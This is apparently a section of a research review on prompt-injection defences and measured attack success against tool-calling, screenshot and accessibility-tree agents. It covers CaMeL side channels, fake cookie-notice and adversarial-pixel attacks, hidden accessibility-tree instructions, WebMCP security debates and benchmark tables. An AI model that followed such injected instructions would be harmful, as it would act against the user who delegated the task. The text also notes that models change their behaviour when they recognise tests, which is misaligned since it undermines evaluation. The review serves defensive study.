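Some requests can't be planned in advance because the user wants the agent to do what a document says. According to Costa and colleagues, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and over 40% of its bank and Slack tasks require a sequence of actions that depends on the data. Many of the bank tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

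Typed release helps when a few numbers or categories are enough, as in Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further and lets the agent that reads untrusted text use tools, but the software restricts which calls the agent can make after reading it. Randori lets its planner endorse particular data before the planner receives any outside text. This raised the share of bank tasks that Qwen3.7-plus completed from 62.5% to 75.0%.

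Endorsement also allowed Randori's only two failures. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With endorsement off, the software blocked both the attack and the legitimate task. Garby and colleagues regard this as the limit of such defences, and I agree. If the user has delegated the decision to a document, provenance can show who could have written it but not whether its request is legitimate.

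### Side channels

Even correct tags can miss information that leaks through what the program does. FIDES tracks only data that passes directly from one value to another, so someone who can observe the order of the agent's tool calls may still learn something about the data that determined that order. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because a stricter rule would forbid most useful actions after the agent had read anything secret.

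Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. A later step can then send an email that reveals the balance. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks tags. Whether an attempt failed can reveal one bit, so repeated attempts could leak a whole secret. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text made it count as trusted, which is a plain bug and probably the most serious of these problems for injection.

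Randori is built on a small programming language whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof of its information-flow rules. It tests its program on an artificial copy of the environment until the program works, and only then runs it on real data, so outside text can't influence the retries. The proof doesn't cover some channels, such as whether a program finishes, and it relies on the developer's labels.

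An attacker who can only send an email would struggle to use most of these leaks, because the planner writes the program and the email can't make it write one that leaks. The user who pays Norvale's invoices is more likely to be harmed by a false amount than by a leak.

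## Whether the same boundary can be built for agents that read screens

CaMeL can write its whole program before anything opens Norvale's email because what each tool does and the kind of value it returns are specified in advance. For an agent that works through the screen, where to click depends on the page, which may contain an attacker's text. An injection can reach the planning model if it looks at the screen, but without looking, it has to plan clicks without seeing where the buttons are or whether they exist.

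A policy also cannot check what a click will do from the call alone. `send_money(recipient, amount)` specifies the action, but `click(412, 230)` might pay Norvale, delete a draft or open an advertisement, depending on what is at that position. And because a screenshot has no fields, types or provenance, the interpreter can only tag the image as a whole, which gives the user's own text and strangers' text the same tag.

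### Planning before looking

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to the screen. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a program with branches for all the screens it thinks the agent might meet. A quarantined vision model then answers narrow questions as the program runs. The program works in a repeated sequence:

1. It asks the vision model to describe some aspect of the current screen, or reads the page's elements.
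2. It has a model compare that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The answer determines which branch runs.
3. It clicks or types, using coordinates that the vision model found.

A much simplified plan for finding the amount due in the user's webmail might look like this:

```python
open_page(webmail)
seen = describe_screen("anything covering the inbox")
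if matches(seen, "a cookie notice is open"):
    click(find("button that closes the notice"))
click(find("newest email from Norvale Paper"))
amount = read_screen("amount due", output=float)
```

The planner included the cookie branch because cookie notices are common, and it receives no information about whether one appeared. An email containing instructions to forward the user's mail can't add a forwarding step to this program.

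Plans are longer when the planner has to guess what the screen will show. On AgentDojo, where the tools return structured data, CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines and 4 branches. Most of those branches depended only on values inside the plan, so the planner could work out the cases beforehand. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, the new plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

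### How much of the performance is left

The paper's headline result is that the isolated agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The researchers tested it on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete as an ordinary agent. They generated five plans for each task and counted the task as done if any of them worked, which gave 62 successes. With a single plan, the agent completed 31 tasks, or 28%.

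The single-plan figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because picking the best of five requires knowing which one worked, and on a real account a failed attempt may already have sent or deleted something. However, the test excluded tasks that Claude had failed by itself, so the results don't count any of those that the isolated agent might have completed.

Foerster and colleagues report that isolation raised the score of UI-TARS, a small open model, from 24.4% to 29.0% on the whole benchmark, but the 29.0% is with three plans allowed per task. With one plan, the score works out at about 22%, slightly below the ordinary agent's 24.4%.

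The planner mattered more than the model that read the screen. Three quite different vision models scored within about three percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks, whereas the number of tasks completed on a smaller set varied widely with the planner. All the planners date from 2025, so today's models would probably do better. The design used only 1.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, while a version modelled on FIDES used almost 30 times as many because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

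### Branch steering on a screen

In branch steering, an attacker leaves the plan intact but misleads the model that reports what is on the screen, so that the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. This affects API agents too, but it is more serious on a screen because the planned action is to click wherever the vision model finds a certain button. An attacker who misleads that model also decides what the click does.

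In the webmail example, the advertisement above the message list could look like a cookie notice. The program would then follow the planner's branch for cookie notices exactly as written, and its click would open the advertiser's site.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with fake cookie notices in advertising banners. Most browsing plans check for cookie notices, so the attacker needs to know little about the user's task. Hijacking something specific, such as a bank transfer, would usually take several coordinated deceptions that match the plan. In a second attack, small changes to a banner's pixels made the vision model return coordinates on the banner when it was asked to locate something else.

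The researchers tested two checks against these attacks:

- Comparing the screenshot with the page's structure caught the fake notice when the structure marked the banner as an advertisement. It failed with interactive banners, which could replace that marking.
- Asking a second, independent model for its opinion worked poorly. The model struggled to distinguish fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking harmless pages. The altered pixels got past it even in a strict setting with many false alarms.

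These tests assumed that the attacker knew the task and could roughly predict the plan, which is a lot to assume for most tasks but less so for cookie notices. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. They conclude that any defence of the data in a screen agent's plan will be probabilistic.

### Labelling elements by who supplied them

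Besides the pixels it displays, a browser has data on which site each frame came from and how the page's elements fit together. Software can use this data to attach labels in the browser before the model receives any input.

*SPIDES* (2026) describes a browser agent built on this idea. It labels every element from an untrusted site as untrusted. On other sites, the operator can label elements, for instance marking a product review as untrusted or a card number as private. The software carries these labels into the text outline that the agent reads and replaces the marked parts with variable names. The agent can ask to see a variable's contents, but its whole conversation then takes on the stricter label. If it opens the card number, for example, it is allowed to send what it writes afterwards to fewer sites.

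Ordinary software enforces the masking and the limits on each browser action, but the labels depend on the site's operator. SPIDES treats elements without an annotation as trusted, so if a shop forgets to mark its reviews, the planner sees them unmasked.

*Prismata* (2026) tackles pages where nobody has done the labelling. It treats the page as a tree and assigns each element a trust label, which limits what the agent may do there. The danger is that an injection could influence its own label. The paper calls a label injection-free if no untrusted content on the element's path through the tree went into the decision, and it distinguishes three cases:

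- The injection lies off the path to the element the agent needs, so it can't affect the decision about that element.
- The injection lies on the path, but the page's structure reveals where the content came from before the labeller reads it. The software can restrict the element in time.
- The injection lies on the path and nothing in the structure gives it away. The labeller may then read the injection while deciding, and the guarantee no longer holds.

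Even in the last case, the damage stays within elements whose path contains the injection. A comment in a clearly marked comment section should fall into the second case. A site that displays visitors' text in the same kind of element as its own notices could produce the third.

### Dropping third-party frames

A simpler rule is to give the agent the page's accessibility tree without any frames from other sites. The browser can enforce this without a model because it loaded each frame from a known address. If the software also blanks out those frames in screenshots, the rule should keep a fake cookie notice in an advertiser's frame from reaching the agent. This is more reliable than looking for the word "Advertisement" in the page's structure, which the banner's code may be able to change.

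The rule doesn't filter text that the site serves itself, so Norvale's email and a stranger's email both reach the model. Payment forms and genuine cookie notices often come from other companies in separate frames, so the rule removes them too, and the agent may get stuck without them. Exempting those companies brings back some of the risk, and the model still has to judge everything that remains on the page.

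### Reading one value from a small region

The software could crop the screenshot to the preview pane, pass the cropped image to the quarantined model, and accept only a number in return. This type check would be as strict as one on an API field.

The software still relies on the model to read the right number and on the region to show the right invoice. If the layout has changed or another email is open, the model may read a number accurately but take it from the wrong invoice. An API avoids this error because the request names the record. Fixed regions therefore suit programs whose screens rarely change. If a model has to choose the region, it must first see the whole screen, including whatever the attacker put there.

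A numeric type is also less protective when the number is a position. The function that finds a button returns only two coordinates, which can't contain an instruction but can select any button on the screen. A program can limit this by accepting only positions inside a particular window or on an approved element, if it gets the locations of those from a source other than the screenshot.

### Checking the action instead of the screen

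Google recommends adding a critic, a second model that compares a planned tool call with the user's request, usually without seeing untrusted content. The critic can do this for a payment function because the name and arguments describe the action. For a click, it receives only two screen coordinates. It can look at the screen to see what is at that location, but then an attacker can try to deceive it too.

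The effect of a click is easier to check. When the agent presses "Pay" on a bank's website, the browser sends the bank a request that normally includes the account and the amount. Software between the browser and the bank can stop any payment to an account that isn't on the user's list, whatever the screen showed. Foerster and colleagues describe CeLLMate, a system that applies such rules to a browser agent's web requests.

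Someone still has to work out which requests matter on each site and write rules for them. When the rules allow an action, the software relies on the agent's model to get the details right, and the model could pay the right supplier the wrong amount. The method is also hard to extend to the whole desktop, because a click in a spreadsheet program or a system dialog sends no web request, and desktop programs have no common protocol through which software could inspect the action.

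### WebMCP: tools offered by the page

Websites could also let agents call functions instead of clicking. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets a page register its own functions as tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. An agent gets the list of tools from the browser and calls one with named arguments. The browser then runs the page's code in the user's logged-in session, without a separate MCP server. A webmail page might offer one tool that searches messages and another that returns an invoice's amount.

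The proposal is still experimental. *WebMCP*, a draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. Chrome offers the feature as an origin trial, a limited period in which websites can sign up to test it. Nabors's *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (2026) reports that the trial runs through version 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports the feature. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated December 2, lists it as available for testing in Edge from version 159. Southern's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were already putting WebMCP into live products in August.

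A demonstration page, Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, describes reading pages and screenshots as vulnerable to prompt injection and calling declared tools as more secure. But in the group's own security work, Huang's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025) lists tool descriptions and tool output as two routes for injection. A month later, W3C's *11 webmachinelearning minutes* (2025) recorded prompt injection as the top-level security consideration and tool input as a third route.

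This analysis was slow to reach the specification. In February 2026, Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that the draft's security section contained only a link to a separate document. W3C's *14 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026) record a proposal in May to move that document into the specification. At that point, the group had no draft of a formal threat model.

By default, the browser doesn't let a frame from another site register tools, so an advertisement can't offer the agent a fake "pay" function. Other sites also can't see or call a page's tools unless the page allows it. These rules establish which site supplied a tool, which a screenshot can't do.

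Structured tool calls don't establish who wrote the text a tool returns. Google warns that a trustworthy site's tool may pass on malicious instructions in third-party data such as user comments. A shop's review tool has to return reviews, and a webmail tool will return strangers' messages too. The schema doesn't prevent this because it describes the tool's input. In the example given by *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, the output is a plain string.

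For such cases, a site can set a flag called `untrustedContentHint` to tell the agent that a tool's output includes text from users or other outside sources. Chrome for Developers (2026) asks sites to consider using the flag and suggests keeping each tool's output under 1,500 characters. That limit is several times the length of the issue title used to take over Cline's agent in tests.

The flag's effect depends on the agent. Google recommends mentioning the flag in the system prompt and marking flagged output with spotlighting, but both measures work only if the model acts on them. Google lists the system-prompt instruction among its "deterministic" safeguards, which seems too strong a label. A system like FIDES could make better use of the flag by treating flagged output as untrusted and hiding it from the planner. It would still depend on the site to set the flag, and the flag covers a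 tool's whole output, including harmless fields.

WebMCP also makes it harder to plan everything in advance. Each page registers its own tools and can change them as its state changes, so the list of tools may not be available to the planner until the agent has opened the page. The tool descriptions also come from the site, so letting the planner read them means trusting the site's operator. That is reasonable for the user's bank but not for an unfamiliar site from a search result.

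### The dispute over WebMCP's security

W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records an unfinished review of WebMCP by the Technical Architecture Group, which advises W3C on the design of the web. Some members worried that standardising WebMCP would also standardise security and privacy holes with no known solution. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts, replied that agents already use websites and can leak data through an ordinary form, so the problem has to be fixed at another layer. Supporters argued that WebMCP should be compared with agents that read the page today.

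WebMCP doesn't create the injection problem, and a narrow tool can return much less attacker-written text than a page contains. But, as Microsoft notes, WebMCP doesn't stop an agent from using the page's other controls, so the agent may still read the screen in addition to receiving tool output.

Some reviewers would prefer to improve the page's markup, which would also help people who use screen readers. One of them noted that sites were already putting text meant for agents into accessibility attributes. In an August comment on the review, Farolino (2026) answered that agents are slower and less accurate when they operate the page itself. That may be a good reason to adopt tools, but it isn't evidence that the tools resist injection.

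### Can screens support an enforced boundary?

The reason to doubt that the same boundary can be built for screens is that some model has to decide which part of the picture is the button, and anyone who can draw on the screen can try to influence that decision. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, but both used other models, and the attacks got past those too. On this view, planning in advance only moves the problem to the vision model, because its coordinates determine what each click does.

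The fixed plan still blocks a large class of attacks. No wording in an email can add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger, and the user can read the plan before it runs. But the agent is less flexible, because the planner has to anticipate the starting screen and every likely obstacle, and it can't handle a request to do whatever a document says. That last limit applies to CaMeL with APIs too. Foerster and colleagues argue that many desktop tasks depend less on the screen than they appear to, though the single-plan results show that the loss of flexibility is still large.

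The two sides are largely talking about different guarantees. A screen agent can be held to a fixed list of steps, but pixels alone aren't enough to enforce what each click does. The substitutes that add this control use other information, such as a frame's address, an annotation in the page or the request the browser sends. A browser agent can therefore get fairly close to the boundary that API agents have, but an agent that sees only a picture of the desktop can't.

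Agents can't practically avoid screens altogether. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, Le Hegaret (2026) thinks MCP is unlikely ever to offer as many endpoints as there are websites. In tests by Fan and colleagues, some desktop tasks, such as recolouring a slide, had no suitable tool, so the agent had to look at the screen.

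## Measured attack success against screenshot and page-structure agents

Agents can't avoid screens entirely, so it matters which way of reading them is hardest to attack. An agent can take a screenshot, read the page's structure as text (usually its accessibility tree), or do both. The mailbox count showed that these forms expose the agent to different amounts of attacker-written text. Few experiments separately test whether a model also obeys the same injection more readily in one form than in another.

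### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test keeps the model, task, attack wording and permitted actions the same and changes only what the agent observes. In the mailbox example, the agent would look for Norvale's invoice once using a screenshot and once using the accessibility tree, with the same malicious email in the list and the same ability to send mail.

Any of these conditions can change the result more than the type of observation does. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro with malicious emails. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for summaries. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried 630 attacks on each of six models, and the success rate ranged from 13% for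 GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Injections with a button worked more than three times as often as those with a link.

It is hard to keep permitted actions the same when comparing screenshot and page-structure agents, because a screenshot agent usually clicks at coordinates, while a page-structure agent specifies an element. Some researchers draw the element numbers on the screenshot so that both agents can give the same commands.

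Attack success also depends on how well the agent uses each type of input. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on hospital paperwork, found that they generally completed more tasks with accessibility trees than with screenshots alone. An agent that operates a page better can also carry out an attacker's instructions better, so a higher rate of completed attacks doesn't necessarily mean the agent is easier to fool.

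### VPI-Bench

The visual prompt injection (VPI) benchmark, presented at ICLR 2026, has 306 cases on imitations of five platforms. The attack arrives in a pop-up advertisement on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, in a chat message on Messenger, and in an email in the email client. The malicious tasks include uploading a private file, deleting files and running commands.

Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. Anthropic's computer-use agent worked from screenshots and had access to the whole machine. The other kind used Browser Use, an open-source framework that reads the page's structure and can also give the model images. Three language models decided by majority vote whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. In a sample of 100 runs, their decisions matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

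The table gives attempted and completed attacks as percentages.

| Platform | Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Browser Use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Browser Use, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6 / 4.4 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Booking.com | 17.8 / 12.2 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 84.2 |
| BBC News | 1.1 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 96.5 |
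| Messenger | 53.9 / 51.3 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
| Email | 46.2 / 44.9 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pop-up results differ by 60 to 80 points between the computer-use agent and the browser agents, but screenshots may not explain the gap because the agents also faced different cases. Anthropic's computer-use agent had 219, mostly about local files and commands, and the browser agents had the other 87, mostly about files on Google Drive. Anthropic's agent also came with a separate injection detector. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the detector and to Anthropic's training, but the training can't explain the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since the same model ran in both kinds of agent.

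The gap also depends on where the attack appears. It disappears on email and reverses on Messenger, although Messenger had only 13 cases for one agent and 10 for the other. If screenshots or the detector gave a general advantage, it should have shown up on email and Messenger too.

The benchmark's attacks don't depend on vision, despite its name, because the injected text is in the page's HTML as well as on the screen. DeepSeek-V3, which can't read images, attempted every pop-up attack on the three sites, so the text must have reached it through the page's structure.

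These models are now old. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, reran 50 cases on the original pages with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, giving both models a screenshot and an accessibility tree. Each model attempted the attacker's task in 3 of 25 cases. One of these six attempts came from the 30 pop-up cases, and five came from the 20 message and email cases. Most attempts ended at a real Google login page, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks would have succeeded. Pop-ups are much less effective than they were against the 2024 and 2025 models, but instructions in a message the agent has to read still sometimes work.

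### WASP and the difference between starting and finishing

An attack can fail because the agent ignores the injection, or because it starts to follow the injection but doesn't finish the attacker's task. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured these outcomes separately, using copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and of a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could write only what an ordinary user can, such as an issue or a post.

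The user asked for something simple, such as a comment or an upvote. The attacker had 21 goals, including becoming an owner of the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Two user tasks per site and two wordings of the attack brought the total to 84 cases. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted it. A program then checked the site's state to see whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

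| Model | What the agent reads | Diverted | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, pages as tool results | tree | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | tree | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | tree and numbered screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1, pages as tool results | tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o-mini looks perfectly safe in the last column but badly exposed in the one before it. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". In one set of GPT-4o runs that they labelled by hand, the agent took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half, but then often clicked something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The more capable o1 was more likely to complete the attacker's goal once it had taken a first step.

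The diversion rate is better for comparing forms of observation because it depends less on how well the agent operates the site. The completion rate is closer to a measure of harm, but it can understate the damage. For example, some malicious tasks in VPI-Bench required the agent to upload a file and then delete it. An agent that uploaded the file but failed to delete it is counted as not completing the attack, even though the attacker has the file.

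Even the diversion rates in the table aren't a general comparison of screenshots with trees, because the Claude agents differed from the others in model, memory and available actions. Only the two GPT-4o rows come from the same set-up. In half the cases, the attacker also put the instruction in the address of a link. The GPT-4o agents received the current address as text, while a screenshot agent would have had to read it in the browser's address bar.

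WASP's original attacks are now too weak to be informative. *ceLLMate* (2025), the paper on the web-request filter mentioned earlier, notes that they seldom succeed from start to finish as models improve. The paper instead tests the filter with scripts that carry out 12 of the attacker's goals directly, as if an injection had already taken over the agent. Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the attacks for their own tests. They replaced a conspicuous issue title about a thief with ordinary titles, and changed the user's request so that the agent had to read the malicious issue before choosing its reply.

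Saban imitated the techniques in WASP and three other studies and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None worked in 40 runs, though the true success rate could still be several percent. Newer models may also behave differently because they can tell when they are being tested. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues had six frontier models classify recorded runs from WASP and three other benchmarks. The models labelled more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations, and the researchers found that this awareness affects behaviour. A low success rate on WASP may therefore not carry over to a real website.

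### One agent with different observations

In the largest paired test, Liao and colleagues gave the agents in RedTeamCUA either a screenshot alone or a screenshot with an accessibility tree.

| Agent | Attempted, screenshot | Attempted, with tree | Completed, screenshot | Completed, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.2% | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 48.8% | 41.4% | 33.0% |
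| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer-use tools | 74.4% | 58.7% | 31.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer-use tools | 64.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 33.8% | 30.9% | 20.7% |
| Operator, attentive user | 14.1% | 11.7% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Adding the tree lowered the attempt rate for every agent and the completion rate for all but one. Part of this is lost skill, since the agents built for computer use also completed the user's own task less often with the tree, by about 11 to 16 percentage points. For the other three agents, that drop was under 4 points while their attempt rates fell by 12 to 15 points, so lost skill can't explain their results.

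The two columns also don't seem to cover the same cases. The rates with the tree all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 212 to 216, about a quarter of the benchmark, while the screenshot rates are for the full set. The benchmark has four variants of 216 cases each, and some are easier to resist than others. GPT-4o still completed a smaller share of the attacks with the tree (54%) than with screenshots alone in any variant (about 64% or more). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was also lower with the tree than in any screenshot variant. But both Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents, and Operator with an approving user, resisted attacks about as well with screenshots alone in at least one variant as they did with the tree, so their lower rates with the tree could come entirely from the choice of cases.

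WASP compared two GPT-4o agents, one that received the page structure as a tree and one that also received a screenshot. The attack wording and element numbers were the same for both. The tree-only agent was diverted in 27 of 84 runs and the agent with the screenshot in 36, while completed attacks rose from one to three. When the system prompt warned about injections, the counts of diverted runs were 14 and 19. The increases are small enough to be chance, but they fit with the RedTeamCUA results, where agents with only a screenshot did worst.

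Other paired tests found almost no difference. Korgul and colleagues tested screenshots, trees and full HTML, separately and together, and found very small differences in attack success. They count an attack as successful as soon as the agent clicks the injected button or link, which removes most of the effect of agent skill on the results. In the pop-up study described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo clicked almost as often with numbered elements and a tree as with a plain screenshot.

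### Is the same text more persuasive in a picture?

Liao and colleagues suggest that the tree helps because a model recognises an injection more easily in text, but another of their tests gives this little support. They asked three models to detect injections on the 50 pages where attacks had worked best, once from the tree and once from a screenshot. GPT-4o caught 8% from the tree and 30% from the screenshot, GPT-4.1 caught 28% from the tree and 2% from the screenshot, and o4-mini caught 10% from each.

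Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite in the earlier experiments that converted tool results into images, where models obeyed the images less often than text. They first showed this with harmless instructions, giving six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one in an image, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. Each model followed nearly every instruction when it came alone. When the two conflicted, the models were between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as likely to follow the text as the image.

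In AgentDojo tests with seven fixed attack templates, converting the text to an image lowered the attack success rate from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 50.8% to 12.3% for Kimi-K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were at or below 1% with both text and images, so fixed attacks no longer show a meaningful difference between the two for the strongest models.

Adding a tree to a screenshot did not make the agents in RedTeamCUA easier to attack, although it should have if models simply obeyed text more readily than pictures, because the tree repeats the injection as text. There are two possible explanations, and no test here separates them. One is that a tree also carries structure. It can list the attacker's sentence as a comment under a post, next to other comments, while the image that Zhang and colleagues produced was plain black text on white. The other is that the models differ,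 since the RedTeamCUA comparison used models from 2024 and early 2025 and the image experiments used newer ones.

### Attacks that reach only one form

All of these comparisons use attacks that can be delivered through both screenshots and page structure. Many others reach only one type of agent, and when a benchmark includes them, its mix of attacks determines which agent looks safer.

Hidden labels are the clearest example of an injection that depends on the accessibility tree. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of injection on two open-source frameworks for Android agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. In one, an app displayed harmless text and exposed an extra instruction only in its accessibility tree, so an agent that worked from screenshots alone would never receive it. The other attacks used ordinary places such as notifications, calendar entries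 and the notes field of a contact. In most of them, the goal was to make the agent open the phone's settings, find its build number and report it.

Across all attacks, MobileRun had an attack success rate of 82.2% with Gemma 4 31B and 54.4% with Qwen3.6 35B. Mobile-Use had rates of 75.0% and 15.0% with the same models. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran MobileRun both with and without screenshots, but these totals combine the two settings. Every agent also received the tree, so the experiment can't show how a screenshot-only agent would do. Changing the model in Mobile-Use made a difference of 60 percentage points, larger than any difference found in the paired tests of observation.

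Some attacks work only through the screenshot. In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues alter the pixels of a rendered page so that the screenshot makes the model take an action the attacker chose. An agent that reads only the page structure doesn't receive those pixels. The attacker has to change how the page is drawn, which someone who can only post a comment usually can't do. Faint text and text inside an image are easier to produce, but the model must be able to read them at the screenshot's resolution.

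A screenshot agent may also encounter an injection later than a page-structure agent, because it may have to scroll to see the last email. This delay offers little protection. In VPI-Bench, moving the malicious message from the agent's first screenshot to a later one made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more vulnerable and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less so, but attack success rates stayed high for both. A page-structure tree can also leave out the end of a page. In Saban's tests, the software cut trees off at 4,000 characters, so an injection near the bottom might never have reached the model as text. Saban ruled this out as the reason for the low success rates because attacks placed at the top failed too.

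An agent that reads both the screenshot and the page structure is exposed to attacks through either, but whether this makes it less safe in practice depends on what the model does with the extra text. Saban tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with both inputs by rewriting labels, prefilling form fields and inserting fake alerts, and none of these attacks worked in 40 runs. In RedTeamCUA, agents with both inputs did better than those with only a screenshot, but the injections were visible text, so the page structure gave the attacker no new place to hide them.

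A better test would run the same attacks on a current model with a screenshot, with an accessibility tree and with both, and report hidden and visible attacks separately. Part of the software exists in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several platforms that can run agents in all three ways. However, it measures ordinary performance, not attacks, and its reported experiments use only screenshots because accessibility trees are incomplete or missing in some applications.

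## Measured attack success against tool-calling and screen-operating agents

Tool-calling agents and screen-operating agents differ in both what they read and how they act, and either difference could explain a gap in attack success between them.

Much of the published evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests to attack AI agents and has built an automated attacker called Shade. Anthropic and OpenAI use Gray Swan's tests on new models.

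### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running 13 models. In the tool-use scenarios, attackers put their text in a field of a tool result, such as a message or a review. In the coding scenarios, they put it in code comments, configuration files or descriptions of proposed changes. Computer-use agents worked from screenshots of small web interfaces, such as a booking system, where the text appeared in a sidebar, an advertisement or another place an outsider might control.

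Each scenario started with a recorded conversation that had one gap for the attacker's text. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker's text, placed in a marketing email, has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

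| Setting | Scenarios | Attack success rate per attempt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

(The rates leave out four pilot scenarios, none of them for computer use.)

Attacks on tool-calling agents succeeded about one and a half times as often as attacks on screen agents. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that structured access is safer.

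The pooled rates cover different sets of models. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign 70B can't read images, so they count towards tool use and coding but not computer use. Open models like these were generally easier to attack, so they probably raised the tool-use average. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the computer-use average, because it did far worse on screens than the other models did overall.

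Comparing each model's own rates across settings avoids this problem. According to the paper, every model was most vulnerable in tool use except Claude Opus 4.5, where attacks succeeded in 0.6% of tool-use attempts and 1.1% of computer-use attempts. But the paper's figures also show a higher rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%). The other eight of the ten models tested in both settings were more vulnerable in tool use. The Opus 4.5 exception is much easier to dismiss than Gemini's because it rests on little data, with only about 60 of 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeding across all settings.

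The intervals in the table are narrow because there were so many attempts, but there were only eight computer-use scenarios, and a different eight could have produced a very different rate. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

The success rates also depend on the scoring. Participants could experiment freely before submitting an attack for judging, and the rates count every experiment as an attempt. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Attacks also had to stay hidden to count, which lowers the rates further by excluding cases where the agent did the harm but revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the requirements for its answer, so its overall rate was 8.5%.

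### The same company's benchmark, with the opposite ranking

Gray Swan collects successful attacks from its contests into a benchmark for models that did not take part. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had picked attacks that transferred well between models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

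In these tests, agents were most vulnerable in computer use and least vulnerable in tool use, but this ranking is based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic counts five in 7,124 runs across computer use, tool use and coding, most of them in computer use. One or two successes in tool-use scenarios could have put tool use level with coding.

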